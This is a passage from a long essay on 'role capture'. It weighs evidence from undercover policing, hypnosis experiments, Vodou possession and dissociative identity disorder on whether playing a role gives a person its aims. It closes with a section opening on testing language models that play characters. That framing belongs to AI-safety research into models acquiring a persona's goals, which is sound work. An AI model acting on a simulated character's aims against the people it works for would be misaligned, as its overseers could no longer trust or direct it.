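An officer posed as a drug addict and based the character on a bully he had known. He made himself look filthy and dishevelled, and came to believe he really was an addict. He couldn't drop the persona at home, and his wife would not let him take their children to dancing classes. Police officers who mistook him for an addict confronted him aggressively in the street, and he became afraid of the police. He told Curran that he no longer knew who he was.

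This case is the closest to role capture in Curran's study. The officer had immersed himself in a particular person's character, as simulation would require, but everyone around him was also treating him as an addict. Curran thinks a cover officer who supported him properly might have prevented the crisis by helping him hold on to his identity as a policeman. If so, isolation was at least part of the cause. The interview also gives more evidence that he was confused about who he was than that he had taken on new aims.

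The officer who spoke about understanding people's motivations did change his aims. He had supported drug prohibition, but came to think that his work harmed the vulnerable users he had manipulated to reach more important criminals. He found himself "at odds with my colleagues, but in sympathy with those I was manipulating".

Simulating those users may have helped change his mind, but he had also spent time with them and seen what happened to them. A social worker might reach the same view of drug policy without pretending to be anyone. The officer also felt concern for the users without coming to want drugs himself.

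### Testimony with something at stake

Officers who infiltrated British political groups spent much longer with them than any laboratory participant spends with a partner. The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which began in 2015, is examining undercover operations by police forces in England and Wales since 1968. Much of its work concerns the Special Demonstration Squad, a Metropolitan Police unit that spied on political activists. Newsio's *Police spies sex and lies report finds undercover tactics unjustified* (2023) quotes the interim report by the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, who found that long deployments "inevitably required" officers to befriend activists and enter their personal and political lives.

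*Undercover* (2013), by Paul Lewis and Rob Evans, describes Mike Chitty, an officer in the squad who returned to his undercover identity after his deployment ended. His case is stronger evidence than most because it concerns his actions outside the setting in which he had adopted the role. But the police had moved him to desk work, and colleagues noticed that he was bored. He may have gone back for the company and excitement rather than because he had come to share the activists' aims.

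Testimony to the inquiry is harder to interpret. An officer who deceived an activist into a relationship might say that he had fallen in love, or that he was playing a part throughout. Either account could reduce his blame, because the first makes him seem less cynical and the second presents the relationship as part of his job. Activists can dispute his account of what he said and did, but they have no way to observe his motives.

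In early 2026 the inquiry heard evidence from five former officers, listed in Garden Court Chambers' *Sarah Hemingway questions undercover officer at Undercover Policing Inquiry Tranche 3* (2026). It also heard evidence from 15 people affected by their deployments, according to Pump Court Chambers' *Evidential hearings of Tranche 3 Phase 2 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry*. Its findings are still to come. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry* lists closed hearings in autumn 2026, closing statements in February 2027 and an interim report later that year. In July 2026 the government opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the scope and format of the stages after those on the squad.

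### The agent who blamed Ed

One claim of role capture comes from a criminal trial. In June 1996, a former FBI agent named Eugene Bennett abducted his estranged wife's minister, wrapped him in what he said were explosives and made him summon her to her church. His wife arrived armed and shot at Bennett, who fled home. During a long telephone stand-off with police, he said that an evil presence called Ed was trying to control him, and when he surrendered he said that he had locked Ed in the garage.

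Bennett's lawyers argued that Ed was an alternate personality, left over from the criminal identities he had assumed in 12 years of undercover work. According to the Roanoke Times' *Evil Voice Told Ex-FBI Agent to Attack Wife, Doctor Says* (1997), a defence psychiatrist testified that Bennett had described blackouts and a menacing voice that ordered him to do things against his will. But the psychiatrist first examined him several weeks after his arrest. Prosecutors said Bennett was faking and pointed out that he had already used the alias Edwin Adams, or Ed, to recruit an unwitting accomplice who helped him buy a gun.

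The Roanoke Times' *Jury Finds Ex-FBI Agent Guilty in Strange Plot Against His Wife* (1997) reported that the jury rejected the insanity defence and found Bennett guilty on all nine counts. The jury recommended 61 years in prison, which the judge reduced to 23. The verdict doesn't prove that Bennett invented Ed, because a person can hear voices and still be legally sane. But the plot served Bennett's own purposes in a bitter dispute over divorce and custody, and his defence did not identify any criminal he had played who would have wanted to kill his wife. Even if Ed was real to him, the case doesn't show that Bennett had acquired a character's goal.

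Michel Girodo, who later led the study of trainees, testified at the trial that successful undercover agents run a high risk of mental problems. Years earlier, in *Health and legal issues in undercover narcotics investigations* (Girodo, 1985), he had rejected, based on the evidence, the popular idea that playing a false identity for a long time causes multiple personalities. HuffPost UK includes what appears to be Bennett's case among its examples of identity disturbance without mentioning the verdict. It also describes an FBI agent who was arrested for shoplifting after two and a half years undercover. He admitted using his persona in places unrelated to his work and could not explain why. That would be role capture if his account was accurate, but he too had a reason to excuse his behavior, because he had been arrested.

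### What else changes an undercover officer

Friendship can explain much of the sympathy officers feel for their targets. Canter spoke to an investigator who had joined a company to gather evidence of fraud. She became friendly with her colleagues and felt sorry for them when she testified. Even after her involvement ended, she sometimes forgot who she was supposed to be and which workplace to drive to. Anyone might feel that sympathy for colleagues, and her confusion about where to drive could be habit.

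Undercover work also brings rewards that don't depend on sharing a criminal's outlook. One officer admitted to Canter that he enjoyed the expensive flat, the car and the spending money the police provided for his role. Fear can prolong a role too. Joseph Pistone, who infiltrated the Mafia for six years as Donnie Brasco, wrote that he still travelled in disguise and under false names more than twenty years later. He had helped to convict about 100 Mafia members, so he had good reason to fear retaliation.

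Isolation makes these problems worse. In Farkas's survey, officers who worked alone had more trouble maintaining relationships than those who worked in groups. Together, difficulties such as changed relationships, long assignments and being unable to talk about the work accounted for 55% of the variation in psychiatric symptoms during deployment.

Selection matters as well, because police forces don't choose undercover officers at random. Research cited in the 2025 review links impulsiveness, extroversion and narcissism to misconduct and substance abuse among undercover officers. If forces choose bold people who enjoy deception, some of them would probably get into trouble in any job.

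Research by Lynda Baker, as described by HuffPost UK, found little sign of identity disturbance in policewomen who posed as prostitutes. In related studies, such officers were generally disgusted by the persona but enjoyed the break from routine. They did not have to live among their targets for months, and attracting a client may not require much thought about what a prostitute wants. Their experience suggests that acting a part is not enough to change someone, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of simulating another person.

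Given these other causes, simulation explains only a modest part of what happens to undercover officers. The best evidence that it has any effect comes from the trainees, because those who visualised a persona tended to have it reappear more often, even without danger or criminal company. Among working officers, trying to understand the targets may add to the sympathy that friendship produces. But officers who felt this sympathy usually kept their own aims. Macleod's officers grieved over betraying their criminal friends, yet the police rated about two-thirds of them successful or very successful.

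## Hypnosis and spirit possession

One of the two classes of police trainees used hypnosis to help officers picture an undercover self. Hypnosis also raises the question of role capture more directly, because hypnotised people often say that somebody or something else is acting. A hypnotised man who is told that his arm is getting lighter says that it rose by itself, and a medium says that it was the spirit who danced. If these reports are accurate, hypnotised people and mediums lose more control to a role than most actors do, since an actress playing Juliet knows that she is the one speaking.

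### Two explanations of a rising arm

State theories explain the rising arm by an altered state of consciousness, in which suggestions can change what a person perceives, remembers and controls. Sarbin (1950), in *Contributions to Role-Taking Theory*, proposed that hypnosis is a form of role-taking, an ordinary kind of social behaviour. In his view, the hypnotised man behaves as he thinks a hypnotised person should. People can become involved in a role without deciding to, so Sarbin did not mean that the man is faking.

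Nicholas Spanos, Irving Kirsch and Steven Jay Lynn developed this idea into the sociocognitive account, which explains hypnosis by expectation, social cues and role enactment. The role requires actions to feel involuntary. A man who wants to respond well might imagine a balloon tugging at his wrist and attend to the lightness instead of his own effort. His arm then seems to him to rise by itself. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* reports that researchers now agree that such changes in experience are genuine. Kirsch and Lynn went further than Spanos and argued that all behaviour starts without conscious intention, and that the feeling of having chosen it comes afterwards. On their view, hypnotic responses differ from ordinary actions only in how the person explains them to himself.

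People certainly learn some of the role of a hypnotised person. Orne (1959), in *The nature of hypnosis*, invented a symptom, stiffness in the dominant hand only, and had hypnotised volunteers display it to one class of students but not to another. Students from both classes later underwent hypnosis, mostly with an experimenter who had not been at the lectures and did not know which class each student came from. Five of the nine from the class that saw the symptom developed it, and none of the nine from the other class did.

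The label given to a procedure also affects how well it works. *Gamma power and beta envelope correlation are potential neural predictors* found that describing a standard hypnotic induction as a control procedure lowered ratings of hypnotic depth by 2.46 points on average, while describing an unconventional procedure as hypnosis lowered them by only 0.81. *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* found that white noise worked about as well as standard inductions, which is consistent with the sociocognitive account. But an "embedded" induction worked poorly, so expectation may not be the whole explanation.

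### Fooling the hypnotist

The psychiatrist Martin Orne thought that role-playing explained much of hypnosis but not all of it. To find out what it left unexplained, he compared hypnotised people with people who were faking. When he asked volunteers to pretend, they smiled, performed half-heartedly and asked how they were doing, because they knew he was aware that they were pretending. So he had a second researcher privately ask some participants to fool the hypnotist, who knew that some people might be faking but not which ones.

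Orne (1971) explains in *The simulation of hypnosis* that the fakers should be people who have tried several times to enter hypnosis and failed, because good hypnotic subjects who try to fake it may become hypnotised by accident. He had expected to recognise fakers easily. He noticed a dozen blatant mistakes when he watched them perform for his colleagues, but he still could not pick out the fakers reliably when he was the hypnotist again.

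People faking hypnosis put up with electric shocks and the heat of a match as well as hypnotised people did. Afterwards, the fakers said the match had hurt and frightened them, while the hypnotised people reported little or no discomfort.

One of Orne's comparisons bears on whether hypnosis can give someone another person's needs. In 1951, Ashley, Harper and Runyon hypnotised people, told them they had always been poor or always been rich, and asked them to judge the size of coins. The "poor" participants saw the coins as larger, and the researchers concluded that their new wants and needs had changed what they saw. Orne repeated the experiment with seven hypnotised people and 11 fakers. Both groups produced the same pattern, and 12 of the 18 participants judged the coins significantly larger when "poor". Two judges, who read interviews with the participants but did not see their size estimates,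 concluded that all 12 had guessed that the experimenter hoped for this result. The estimates are therefore not evidence that anyone had acquired a poor person's needs.

Fakers did fail one test. Orne's colleague quietly left his chair and stood behind the participants. Orne suggested to them that the man was still sitting in the chair, then asked them to turn round and say who was behind them. Hypnotised people almost always reported seeing the same man in both places, and blandly explained it as a trick or mirrors. Only two of about 30 fakers reported seeing him twice. Most of the others refused to see or recognise the real man, reasoning that there was only one of him and that they were supposed to see him in the chair.

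Orne called this tolerance of contradictions "trance logic" and considered it a major feature of hypnosis. It shows that the hypnotised participants were not reasoning like the fakers. But someone who vividly imagines a man in a chair and then sees the real man could honestly report both without being in any special state. The fakers had no such experience to report, so they had to guess what a perfect subject would say.

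### When the hypnotist leaves

A faker has no reason to continue without an audience. In *The disappearing hypnotist*, Evans and Orne (1971) staged a power failure to test whether hypnotised people keep responding when the hypnotist leaves. A tape was telling participants to tap their feet to imaginary music when it slurred to a halt and the lights went out. The experimenter muttered about the fuse and hurried from the room.

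In an earlier version, the ceiling light stayed on and the room had an obvious one-way mirror. Five of the six fakers suspected a trick and kept pretending for half an hour. In the improved version, five of the six fakers opened their eyes within seconds of the door closing and shut them again when they heard the experimenter coming back. The six hypnotised participants went on tapping for 10.7 minutes on average and opened their eyes after 16.5. They said coming out of hypnosis was difficult.

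Evans and Orne thought these results were hard to reconcile with a role that depends on an audience. The results count against deliberate pretence, but they are weaker evidence for an altered state, because there was no comparison group of people who were merely relaxing with their eyes shut, and such people may also be slow to get up. In a 1941 study, hypnotised people stayed in the room for about 28 minutes after the hypnotist was called away, and people who had only been relaxing stayed for about 20, but the difference was not significant.

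A posthypnotic suggestion, an instruction to do something after waking, is a better test of whether the role extends beyond its setting. In 1954, Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotised people to scratch an ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". Nine stopped responding when he made the experiment seem over, and seven of those started again when it seemed to resume.

Fisher had set no time limit, so participants may have assumed that the instruction ended with the experiment. In *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968) therefore told participants to touch their foreheads whenever they heard the word "experiment" over the next 48 hours. A secretary used the word casually as they left and again when they arrived the next day. Five of 17 hypnotised people responded to her on both days, but none of 14 fakers did (p = 0.043). On the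 second day all the fakers ignored her, though all but one responded to the hypnotist in the corridor minutes later.

The secretary worked in the same laboratory and knew which group some participants belonged to. In 1987, Spanos and colleagues had students with no apparent link to the study say the cue word elsewhere. Hardly anyone responded, although many still responded to the hypnotist up to a week later. This is strong evidence that posthypnotic behaviour usually stays within its setting, though the five who responded to Orne's secretary may have been exceptions.

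Even when such behaviour persists, hypnosis may not be the reason. *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) describes a study from the 1960s in which 29 students each received 150 postcards and instructions to post one a day. Over 69 days, students given only a posthypnotic suggestion sent about 20 cards on average, compared with about 44 for those given an ordinary request while awake, with or without the suggestion. The request was clearly more effective than the suggestion only among moderately hypnotisable students. But *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (Barnier and McConkey, 1998) reports that highly hypnotisable people also sent more postcards after a request than after a suggestion.

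People who had agreed to a request said they were keeping their word. People given a suggestion more often described a compulsion, and some stopped when the compulsion faded. One of Damaser's participants decided the hypnotist must also have told him to stop. This suggests that a feeling of compulsion can be a weaker motive than an ordinary promise.

### Intending without knowing it

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed a theory that combines parts of both views. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* illustrates the theory with an imaginary mosquito. To hear one buzzing, a person forms the intention to imagine it. He is normally aware of this intention because he also has a thought about it, such as "I am imagining a mosquito". A hypnotised person forms the same intention but has no accurate thought about it, so the buzzing seems to happen to him. Philosophers call thoughts about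 one's own mental states higher-order thoughts, or HOTs, so control without them is called "cold".

If cold control theory is right, people should be able to do deliberately whatever they can do under hypnosis. An early experiment by Orne fits this prediction. Nine hypnotised people held a kilogram weight at arm's length while imagining that it rested on a table. When they were awake and had a little money and pride at stake, eight immediately held it for longer, and the ninth did so the next day.

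The theory also predicts that highly hypnotisable people will be less aware of their intentions in general. In 2016, Peter Lush and colleagues asked people to move whenever they liked and to report when they had first felt the intention to move. Highly hypnotisable people reported later times than less hypnotisable people, and meditators reported earlier times than non-meditators. Both differences were in the predicted directions, although it is hard to judge when an intention begins.

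Brain imaging supports the idea that hypnotic paralysis differs from pretence. In 2009, Yann Cojan and colleagues scanned people who had received a hypnotic suggestion that their left hand was paralysed, and others who were feigning the paralysis. The motor cortex of the hypnotised people still prepared to move the hand when a cue told them to get ready. Those feigning paralysis activated right frontal areas that normally help to stop a movement. In the hypnotised group, activity in those areas did not depend on whether a movement was blocked, and the precuneus became more active, as it did in the actors who answered as Romeo or Juliet.

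The study was small, and its result can be explained without an altered state, because imagining a dead hand and deliberately holding a hand still are different tasks. According to *Hypnosis-induced modulation of corticospinal excitability during motor imagery*, imaging studies of hypnosis have given inconsistent results. The suggestion may also matter more than the hypnosis. In *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements*, people rated their control over their right hand at 9.6 out of 10 without hypnosis and 9.2 under it. The rating fell to 4.0 only after a suggestion that the hand would move without their control or awareness.

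People may do something similar without hypnosis. In the rubber hand illusion, a participant watches a brush stroke a fake hand while another brush strokes her own hand out of sight, and the fake hand begins to feel like hers. In 2020, Lush and colleagues reported that among 353 people, the more hypnotisable felt the illusion more strongly. They proposed that people differ in "phenomenological control", an ability to change their own experience to meet expectations without realising it. Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied in 2022 that the illusion depends on stroking both hands at the same time, and that hypnotisable people are no more sensitive to the timing than others. Both could be right if expectation raises everyone's ratings and simultaneous stroking raises them further.

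Phenomenological control makes reports of role capture harder to interpret. A person may sincerely say that a character took over when he was carrying out an intention of his own that he did not notice. This could be true of the officer who came to believe that he was an addict, and of actors who speak of losing themselves. Testing for lies would not identify such cases, because these people would believe what they said. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* found no link between people's responses to suggestion and their wish to make a good impression.

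### The spirit and its horse

In Haitian Vodou, a spirit, or lwa, "mounts" a worshipper, who becomes its "horse". The anthropologist Alfred Métraux, who described these possessions in *Voodoo in Haiti* (1959), was struck by how theatrical they were. Worshippers grow up watching possessions and learn how each lwa walks, talks and eats. Drummers and singers call a lwa with its own rhythms and songs. A novice may stagger and shake when it arrives, while an experienced worshipper changes quickly. Others then bring the lwa's clothes and props, such as a top hat for Ghede, the spirit of death. When the lwa leaves, the worshipper usually claims to remember nothing.

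This closely resembles what Sarbin and Spanos described in hypnosis. The community teaches the role, which includes the feeling that someone else is acting and the amnesia afterwards. This doesn't mean the possessed person is pretending, just as Orne's students with the stiff hands weren't necessarily pretending.

The lwa's demands often serve the horse's own interests. Zora Neale Hurston, who did fieldwork in Haiti in the 1930s, named her book *Tell My Horse* after the words Ghede uses to begin his remarks. Ghede is rude to the powerful, and Hurston was certain that some people used him to say what they would not dare to say themselves. In *Ecstatic Religion* (1971), the anthropologist I. M. Lewis described a similar pattern among Somali wives. Their spirits demanded fine clothes, perfume and delicate food from the husbands, which a neglected wife might well want anyway.

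Other demands are less convenient for the host. Hurston also tells of a woman who, speaking as Ghede, condemned herself for sleeping with women, announced that he would kill her for it, and then killed herself. If the story is accurate, the spirit's aim was disastrous for her. But the people around her may have condemned her, and she may have come to share their judgement long before she spoke for Ghede.

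Some demands outlast the ritual. A worshipper may marry a lwa, with a ring, and spend certain nights alone for him for years. This is more like keeping a promise than like role capture. She does it because she believes the lwa expects it and because she loves or fears him, and a believer who had never been possessed could have the same reasons.

### A brain's model of who is acting

*Intuitive Self-Models*, a 2024 series of online essays by Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, offers an explanation of both hypnosis and possession. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns a predictive model of itself, much as it learns models of the outside world. In most people, this model includes an "Active Self", which seems to sit in the head and cause every deliberate act. The Active Self is part of how the brain explains its own behaviour, and the brain can learn other explanations.

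Suppose a man admires a hypnotist, who tells him to stand. Normally, he thinks of the hypnotist wanting him to stand, then of himself deciding to, and then he stands. Byrnes's essay on trance suggests that in hypnosis the thought of himself deciding is missing. He still stands because he wants to do what the hypnotist wants, but it seems to him that the hypnotist is moving his body. In Byrnes's model of possession, the spirit takes the hypnotist's place.

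Byrnes uses the model to explain how people induce trances. He takes much of his material from the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who had students put on a mask, look in a mirror and shape their mouths to fit it. Seeing a strange face in the mirror conflicts with the students' usual idea of themselves, which makes it easier for them to attribute their actions to the mask. Johnstone kept the props simple enough for a toddler, because anything that needed thought, such as opening an umbrella, could bring the ordinary self back. He ended the trance by telling the student to take the mask off. Once, when a masked student raised a chair as if to attack him, Johnstone walked up, gave the usual instruction and held the chair while the student obeyed.

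The account implies that a trance changes whom a person credits with an action, but that his reasons for it are still ordinary, such as trust in a teacher or the wish for a new experience. Byrnes draws the same conclusion in the last essay of the series, arguing that people's models of themselves have less to do with their motives than one would expect. The student with the chair fits this conclusion, since he obeyed his teacher even while the mask was supposedly in charge. So do the hypnotised people who posted fewer cards than those who had promised to.

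Byrnes's account is still one researcher's hypothesis, and he says he learned nearly everything he knows about real trances from a single chapter by Johnstone. A reader who had practised hypnosis for years objected in the comments that the hypnotist's status matters much less than the subject's willingness to try out another view of the world. He agreed that Byrnes had found one cause of amnesia after a trance, but thought there were several, and that merely expecting to forget can be enough to cause it. Cold control theory also predicts that a hypnotised person will act on his own intention and attribute it to someone else, so Byrnes would need a case where the two theories disagree to show that the Active Self adds anything. One candidate is the mask class, where he expects novices to lose the trance when they do anything that feels deliberate, such as speaking, however convinced they are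 that masks can talk.

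## Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, experience other identities in the middle of ordinary life, often for years. Possession in Haitian Vodou, by contrast, usually happens among people who know what to expect and have helped to bring it about. For a diagnosis, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires two or more distinct personality states, with marked breaks in the person's sense of self and agency, and recurrent gaps in memory for everyday events, personal information or traumatic experiences. *Electroconvulsive therapy in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder and depression*, a recent case report, cites estimates that 1–3% of people have the disorder, although clinicians rarely diagnose it.

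If one identity can pursue aims the person otherwise rejects, then a human mind can hold a second set of goals and act on it. Whether this is related to simulating other people depends on how the identities form.

### A defence or a learned role

According to the trauma model, the identities are a child's defence against severe and repeated abuse. The child can't escape, so she treats the abuse as someone else's, and her memories of it stay with a separate identity. Colin Ross, a proponent, described the disorder as "a little girl imagining that the abuse is happening to someone else". *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* adds that some people may inherit a tendency to react in this way. It also describes a variant in which trauma stops a young child from ever joining her experiences into one self.

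Nicholas Spanos applied his account of hypnosis to the disorder. In *Multiple identity enactments and multiple personality disorder* (Spanos, 1994), he concluded that multiple identities are goal-directed social behaviour, shaped by what important people expect of the patient. He argued that patients learn the role from books, films, therapists' questions and their own experience. Reported cases rose from 79 by 1970 to about 6,000 by 1986, and the rise began soon after the release of *Sybil*, a book and television film about one patient. But the publicity may also have helped clinicians recognise a condition they had been missing.

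David Gleaves defended the trauma model in 1996. Spanos had died in 1994, so Lilienfeld, Lynn and colleagues replied for him in *Dissociative identity disorder and the sociocognitive model* (1999), which reports Gleaves's main arguments. He pointed out that most patients had never been hypnotized, and that those who had been showed no more symptoms of the disorder than the rest. He thought patients tended to hide their symptoms, which they had usually had for most of their lives. He accepted that a therapist could create extra identities in someone who already had the disorder, but not that therapy could cause the disorder. He also quoted a textbook's remark that students' ability to act as if they had a broken leg doesn't prove that broken legs are unreal.

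Lilienfeld and colleagues answered that the dispute is about where the disorder comes from, not whether people have it, and that leading questions could suggest the role without hypnosis. They also cited two trauma theorists whose figures seem to count against Gleaves. Richard Kluft estimated that only 20% of patients show clear signs when therapy begins, and Frank Putnam estimated that 80% don't know about their other identities before treatment. The number of identities also tends to grow during therapy.

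These figures fit both explanations, because trauma theorists expect therapy to uncover hidden identities. But nobody can test that claim without independent evidence that the identities existed before therapy. Lilienfeld and colleagues also ask why therapy could produce a fifth identity but not a second. The question is fair, but someone who already feels divided may be easier to divide further.

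They specify what would count against each account. The sociocognitive account would be hard to defend if many clear cases appeared in childhood, before therapy and before the child had learned what the disorder looks like. The trauma model would be wrong if most patients had not suffered severe trauma. To find out, researchers would need to follow children over time instead of asking adults what happened to them as children.

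Steven Jay Lynn, one of the seven, later concluded that neither explanation was satisfactory. In *Dissociation and Dissociative Disorders Reconsidered* (Lynn and colleagues, 2022), he and his co-authors trace dissociation to failures in systems that normally serve people well. They list poor sleep, difficulty controlling negative thoughts and feelings, loosely connected thinking, abrupt changes in frame of mind, and mistakes about where a thought came from. On this account, a woman who sleeps badly might have dreamlike thoughts during the day and fail to recognise them as her own. Trauma could worsen these difficulties, and her culture could supply the idea that the thoughts belong to another identity. This seems more plausible than either explanation alone, but the list is long enough to fit almost any patient, and the account doesn't yet explain why only some people with these difficulties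 develop separate identities.

The dispute continues. The recent case report concludes that the evidence consistently supports the trauma model, while the treatment review presents the trauma and sociocognitive models alongside a third, based on schema therapy. Schema therapists think everyone shifts between states, such as feeling like a frightened child or a harsh critic, and that the identities are extreme forms of these states.

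### Coaching healthy people to switch

If the identities are roles, perhaps other people can learn to play them. In *Fact or Factitious?*, Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues (2012) tested whether healthy women could reproduce the bodily differences between patients' identities. The 11 female patients could switch on request between two kinds of identity. The neutral identity focused on daily life and did not regard the traumatic memories as its own. The trauma-related identity remembered the events as personal experiences and reacted to them.

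The researchers coached 18 healthy women with no reported history of trauma to act both identities. Ten were highly prone to fantasy and eight were not. All of them practised for at least two weeks, with written instructions and help by telephone. Each used her own most painful memory in place of a patient's trauma.

The researchers scanned each woman in each identity while she listened to two-minute descriptions of a neutral memory and a painful one. They measured blood flow in the brain, heart rate and blood pressure, and asked her about six emotions and ten bodily sensations.

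Switching identity affected the patients' heart rates differently from those of the fantasy-prone women (p = 0.002) and the less fantasy-prone women (p = 0.010). Only the difference from the fantasy-prone women was significant after correction for the number of tests. The patients' brains were more active in the cortex, including the precuneus, during the neutral identity, and more active in deeper structures such as the caudate nucleus during the trauma-related identity. Neither group of healthy women fully reproduced this pattern. The less fantasy-prone women came closer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a talent for fantasy produced the disorder.

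Reinders and colleagues conclude that the disorder does not have a sociocultural origin, but their results don't establish that. The patients heard about traumatic events, while the healthy women, who had no history of trauma, heard about the worst thing that had happened to them. If a memory isn't very frightening, changing roles can't change the reaction to it much. A better comparison group would be traumatised people without the disorder who learn to act the two identities.

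The healthy women knew they were acting, like the people Martin Orne asked to fake hypnosis, but Spanos's account concerns roles that people enact without realising it, perhaps for years. Reinders and colleagues acknowledge that the practice was brief, but reply that sociocognitive theorists expect a few suggestions to be enough in a motivated, suggestible person. That reply has some force against the strongest versions of the theory. The experiment is good evidence that healthy women can't copy the patients' reactions at will after two weeks of practice. It doesn't show whether trauma, long involvement in a role, or both produced those reactions.

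### What one identity has learned

Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues tested the amnesia between identities. In one of their earlier experiments, a patient learned a list of words, switched to an identity that reported no memory of doing so, and learned a second list. When recalling the second list, she also produced words from the first. Two hours later, the same identity recognised words from the first list. The result was similar for words with unpleasant meanings, although a barrier against painful memories should have blocked them.

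Because critics could object that word lists have nothing to do with a patient's life, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) used personal facts in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that did not. Both identities answered questions about facts such as their favourite food and best friend. The researchers analysed results from nine patients who reported that the second identity did not know the first one's answers.

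Two weeks later, the second identity memorised three new words, such as "pancakes". She then saw words on a screen and had 800 milliseconds to respond to each, pressing "yes" for those three and "no" for any other. Some of the "no" words were the other identity's answers. People are slower to press "no" for a word that means something to them, so a delay on those answers would suggest that she recognised them.

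Patients took 461 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words, 487 to reject the other identity's answers (p = 0.021), and 491 to reject the answers they had given in the identity being tested. Healthy women who were not pretending also took longer to reject their own answers (480 milliseconds) than irrelevant words (449). Amateur actors who had learned to mimic the disorder tried to hide that they recognized the other identity's answers, but failed.

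The patients had evidently kept some memory of the other identity's answers, but the test doesn't establish that they could consciously recall it. Huntjens and colleagues argue against unconscious recognition because it would have made the words feel somewhat more relevant to the patients, and the patients' ratings for the two kinds of word did not differ significantly. But the ratings averaged 3.7 out of 9 for the other identity's answers and 2.6 for irrelevant words, and nine patients are too few to rule out a real difference.

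Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, directly tested what patients recognised. One identity imagined herself in a story, and another then did the same with a second story. In a separate test, each identity did a set of activities, such as drawing shapes or filling cups with water. The researchers then tested the first identity on the material from both identities. Twelve patients took the story test and 14 took the activity test. The researchers compared them with actors who imitated the disorder in competition for a $50 voucher. Other participants received either the first set of material or both sets.

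The table shows the average percentage of details that each group recognised.

| Group | First story | Second story | First activities | Second activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67 | 35 | 79 | 38 |
| Actors | 83 | 1 | 92 | 3 |
| People given the first set only | 86 | 2 | 89 | 10 |
| People given both sets | 84 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

The actors claimed to recognise almost nothing, as people do when they fake amnesia. The patients recognised over a third of what the other identity had experienced, despite reporting no memory of it, but much less than people who had received both sets. A *Correction* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2026) raises the standard deviation for the patients' recognition of the second story from 18 to 36 percentage points. The patients therefore differed greatly, and some may have recognised most of the story while others recognised almost none.

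Marsh and colleagues favour Huntjens's earlier explanation that the amnesia is partly a belief about one's own memory. A patient who believes that an afternoon belonged to someone else may not search her memory for it. If something does come to mind, she may take it for the other identity's memory. Researchers have not yet tested the explanation's prediction that patients who hold this belief more strongly report more amnesia.

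This would be decoupling applied to the patient's own life. It is almost the reverse of carry-over, because she treats her own experiences as someone else's.

### Why the experience can be sincere

None of these results implies that patients are lying. In the trauma model, the defence begins in childhood and is not a deliberate performance. In the sociocognitive account, patients enacting a role are no more pretending than people under hypnosis are, and they can hardly distinguish the role from themselves. Lilienfeld and colleagues think that deliberate faking is rare and happens mainly when someone wants attention or an excuse for a crime.

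The two sides also agree on more than their debate suggests. Trauma theorists accept that culture influences what the identities are like, and that some people have been misdiagnosed with the disorder. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place*, an interview study of psychiatric inpatients, points out that the sociocognitive model allows for trauma as one cause.

People can also come to understand themselves through a diagnosis that specialists later reject. *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Pietkiewicz, Bańbura-Nowak and colleagues, 2021) analysed interviews with six such women. They had identified with the diagnosis and used the idea of separate parts to explain their confusion and conflicting states. Learning about the disorder had affected how their symptoms appeared, and they were disappointed or angry to lose the diagnosis. A study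 of six women chosen for this reason can't show how other patients' identities formed, but it does suggest that people can adopt such an explanation sincerely.

### Whose aims an identity has

An identity can return for testing weeks later and still report the same gaps in memory. But this research selects for stability. Huntjens's patients had to be able to switch on request and finish the tasks without interruption. *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*, a longitudinal study, likewise chose patients who could control their switches between a neutral and a trauma-related identity. Many patients have more than two identities, and those in Huntjens's study reported between 4 and 39.

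A character can be stable without having stable aims. None of these experiments gave two identities the same choice with real consequences. Researchers could offer each identity a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, as in the experiments on delegated choice, and repeat the offers after several months. If the identities differed reliably in how long they would wait, that would be evidence of separate preferences.

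Reinders and colleagues describe identities with different priorities. The neutral identity tries to manage daily life and hide her difficulties, while the trauma-related one freezes or flees when she feels threatened. These priorities could conflict, for example if a woman who wanted to sit through a medical examination found herself running from the room. But both aims, coping and staying safe, would come from her own life rather than from simulating somebody else. Spanos's typical patient had hostile fantasies, bad habits and behaviour that she was ashamed of. If she attributed these to another identity, that identity's aims would also have begun as her own.

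Another of Huntjens's experiments suggests that the identities' likes and dislikes aren't fully separate either. The researchers trained one identity to associate neutral words with something pleasant or unpleasant, and these associations influenced the responses of another identity that reported no memory of the training. One identity's emotional learning evidently affected the other, although liking a word is very different from having a goal.

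Some patients lose control of which identity is present. Of the 19 whom Marsh and colleagues recruited, three dropped out of the story experiment because they couldn't switch, and three because another identity interfered. They had agreed to take part, so the interruptions probably went against what they wanted at the time. This is evidence of conflict or poor control, but not evidence that the intruding identity had a lasting aim of its own.

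Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a study of 12 murderers with the diagnosis, none of whom reported knowing about their other identities. A killing that someone would ordinarily have abhorred would be the clearest case of an identity acting against a person's usual wishes. But murderers who did not know an identity existed could not describe its motives, so evidence of those motives would have to come from other people or from records made before the crime. Like the former FBI agent who blamed "Ed", a defendant may also have much to gain from the diagnosis. Most other patients have no crime to explain, so these cases are a poor guide to them.

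## Language models that play characters

In the experiments on dissociative identity disorder, nobody offered two identities of one patient the same real choice. Researchers can come close to that test with a language model by giving it the same question in several roles, comparing copies from before and after training, and looking for changes inside the model.

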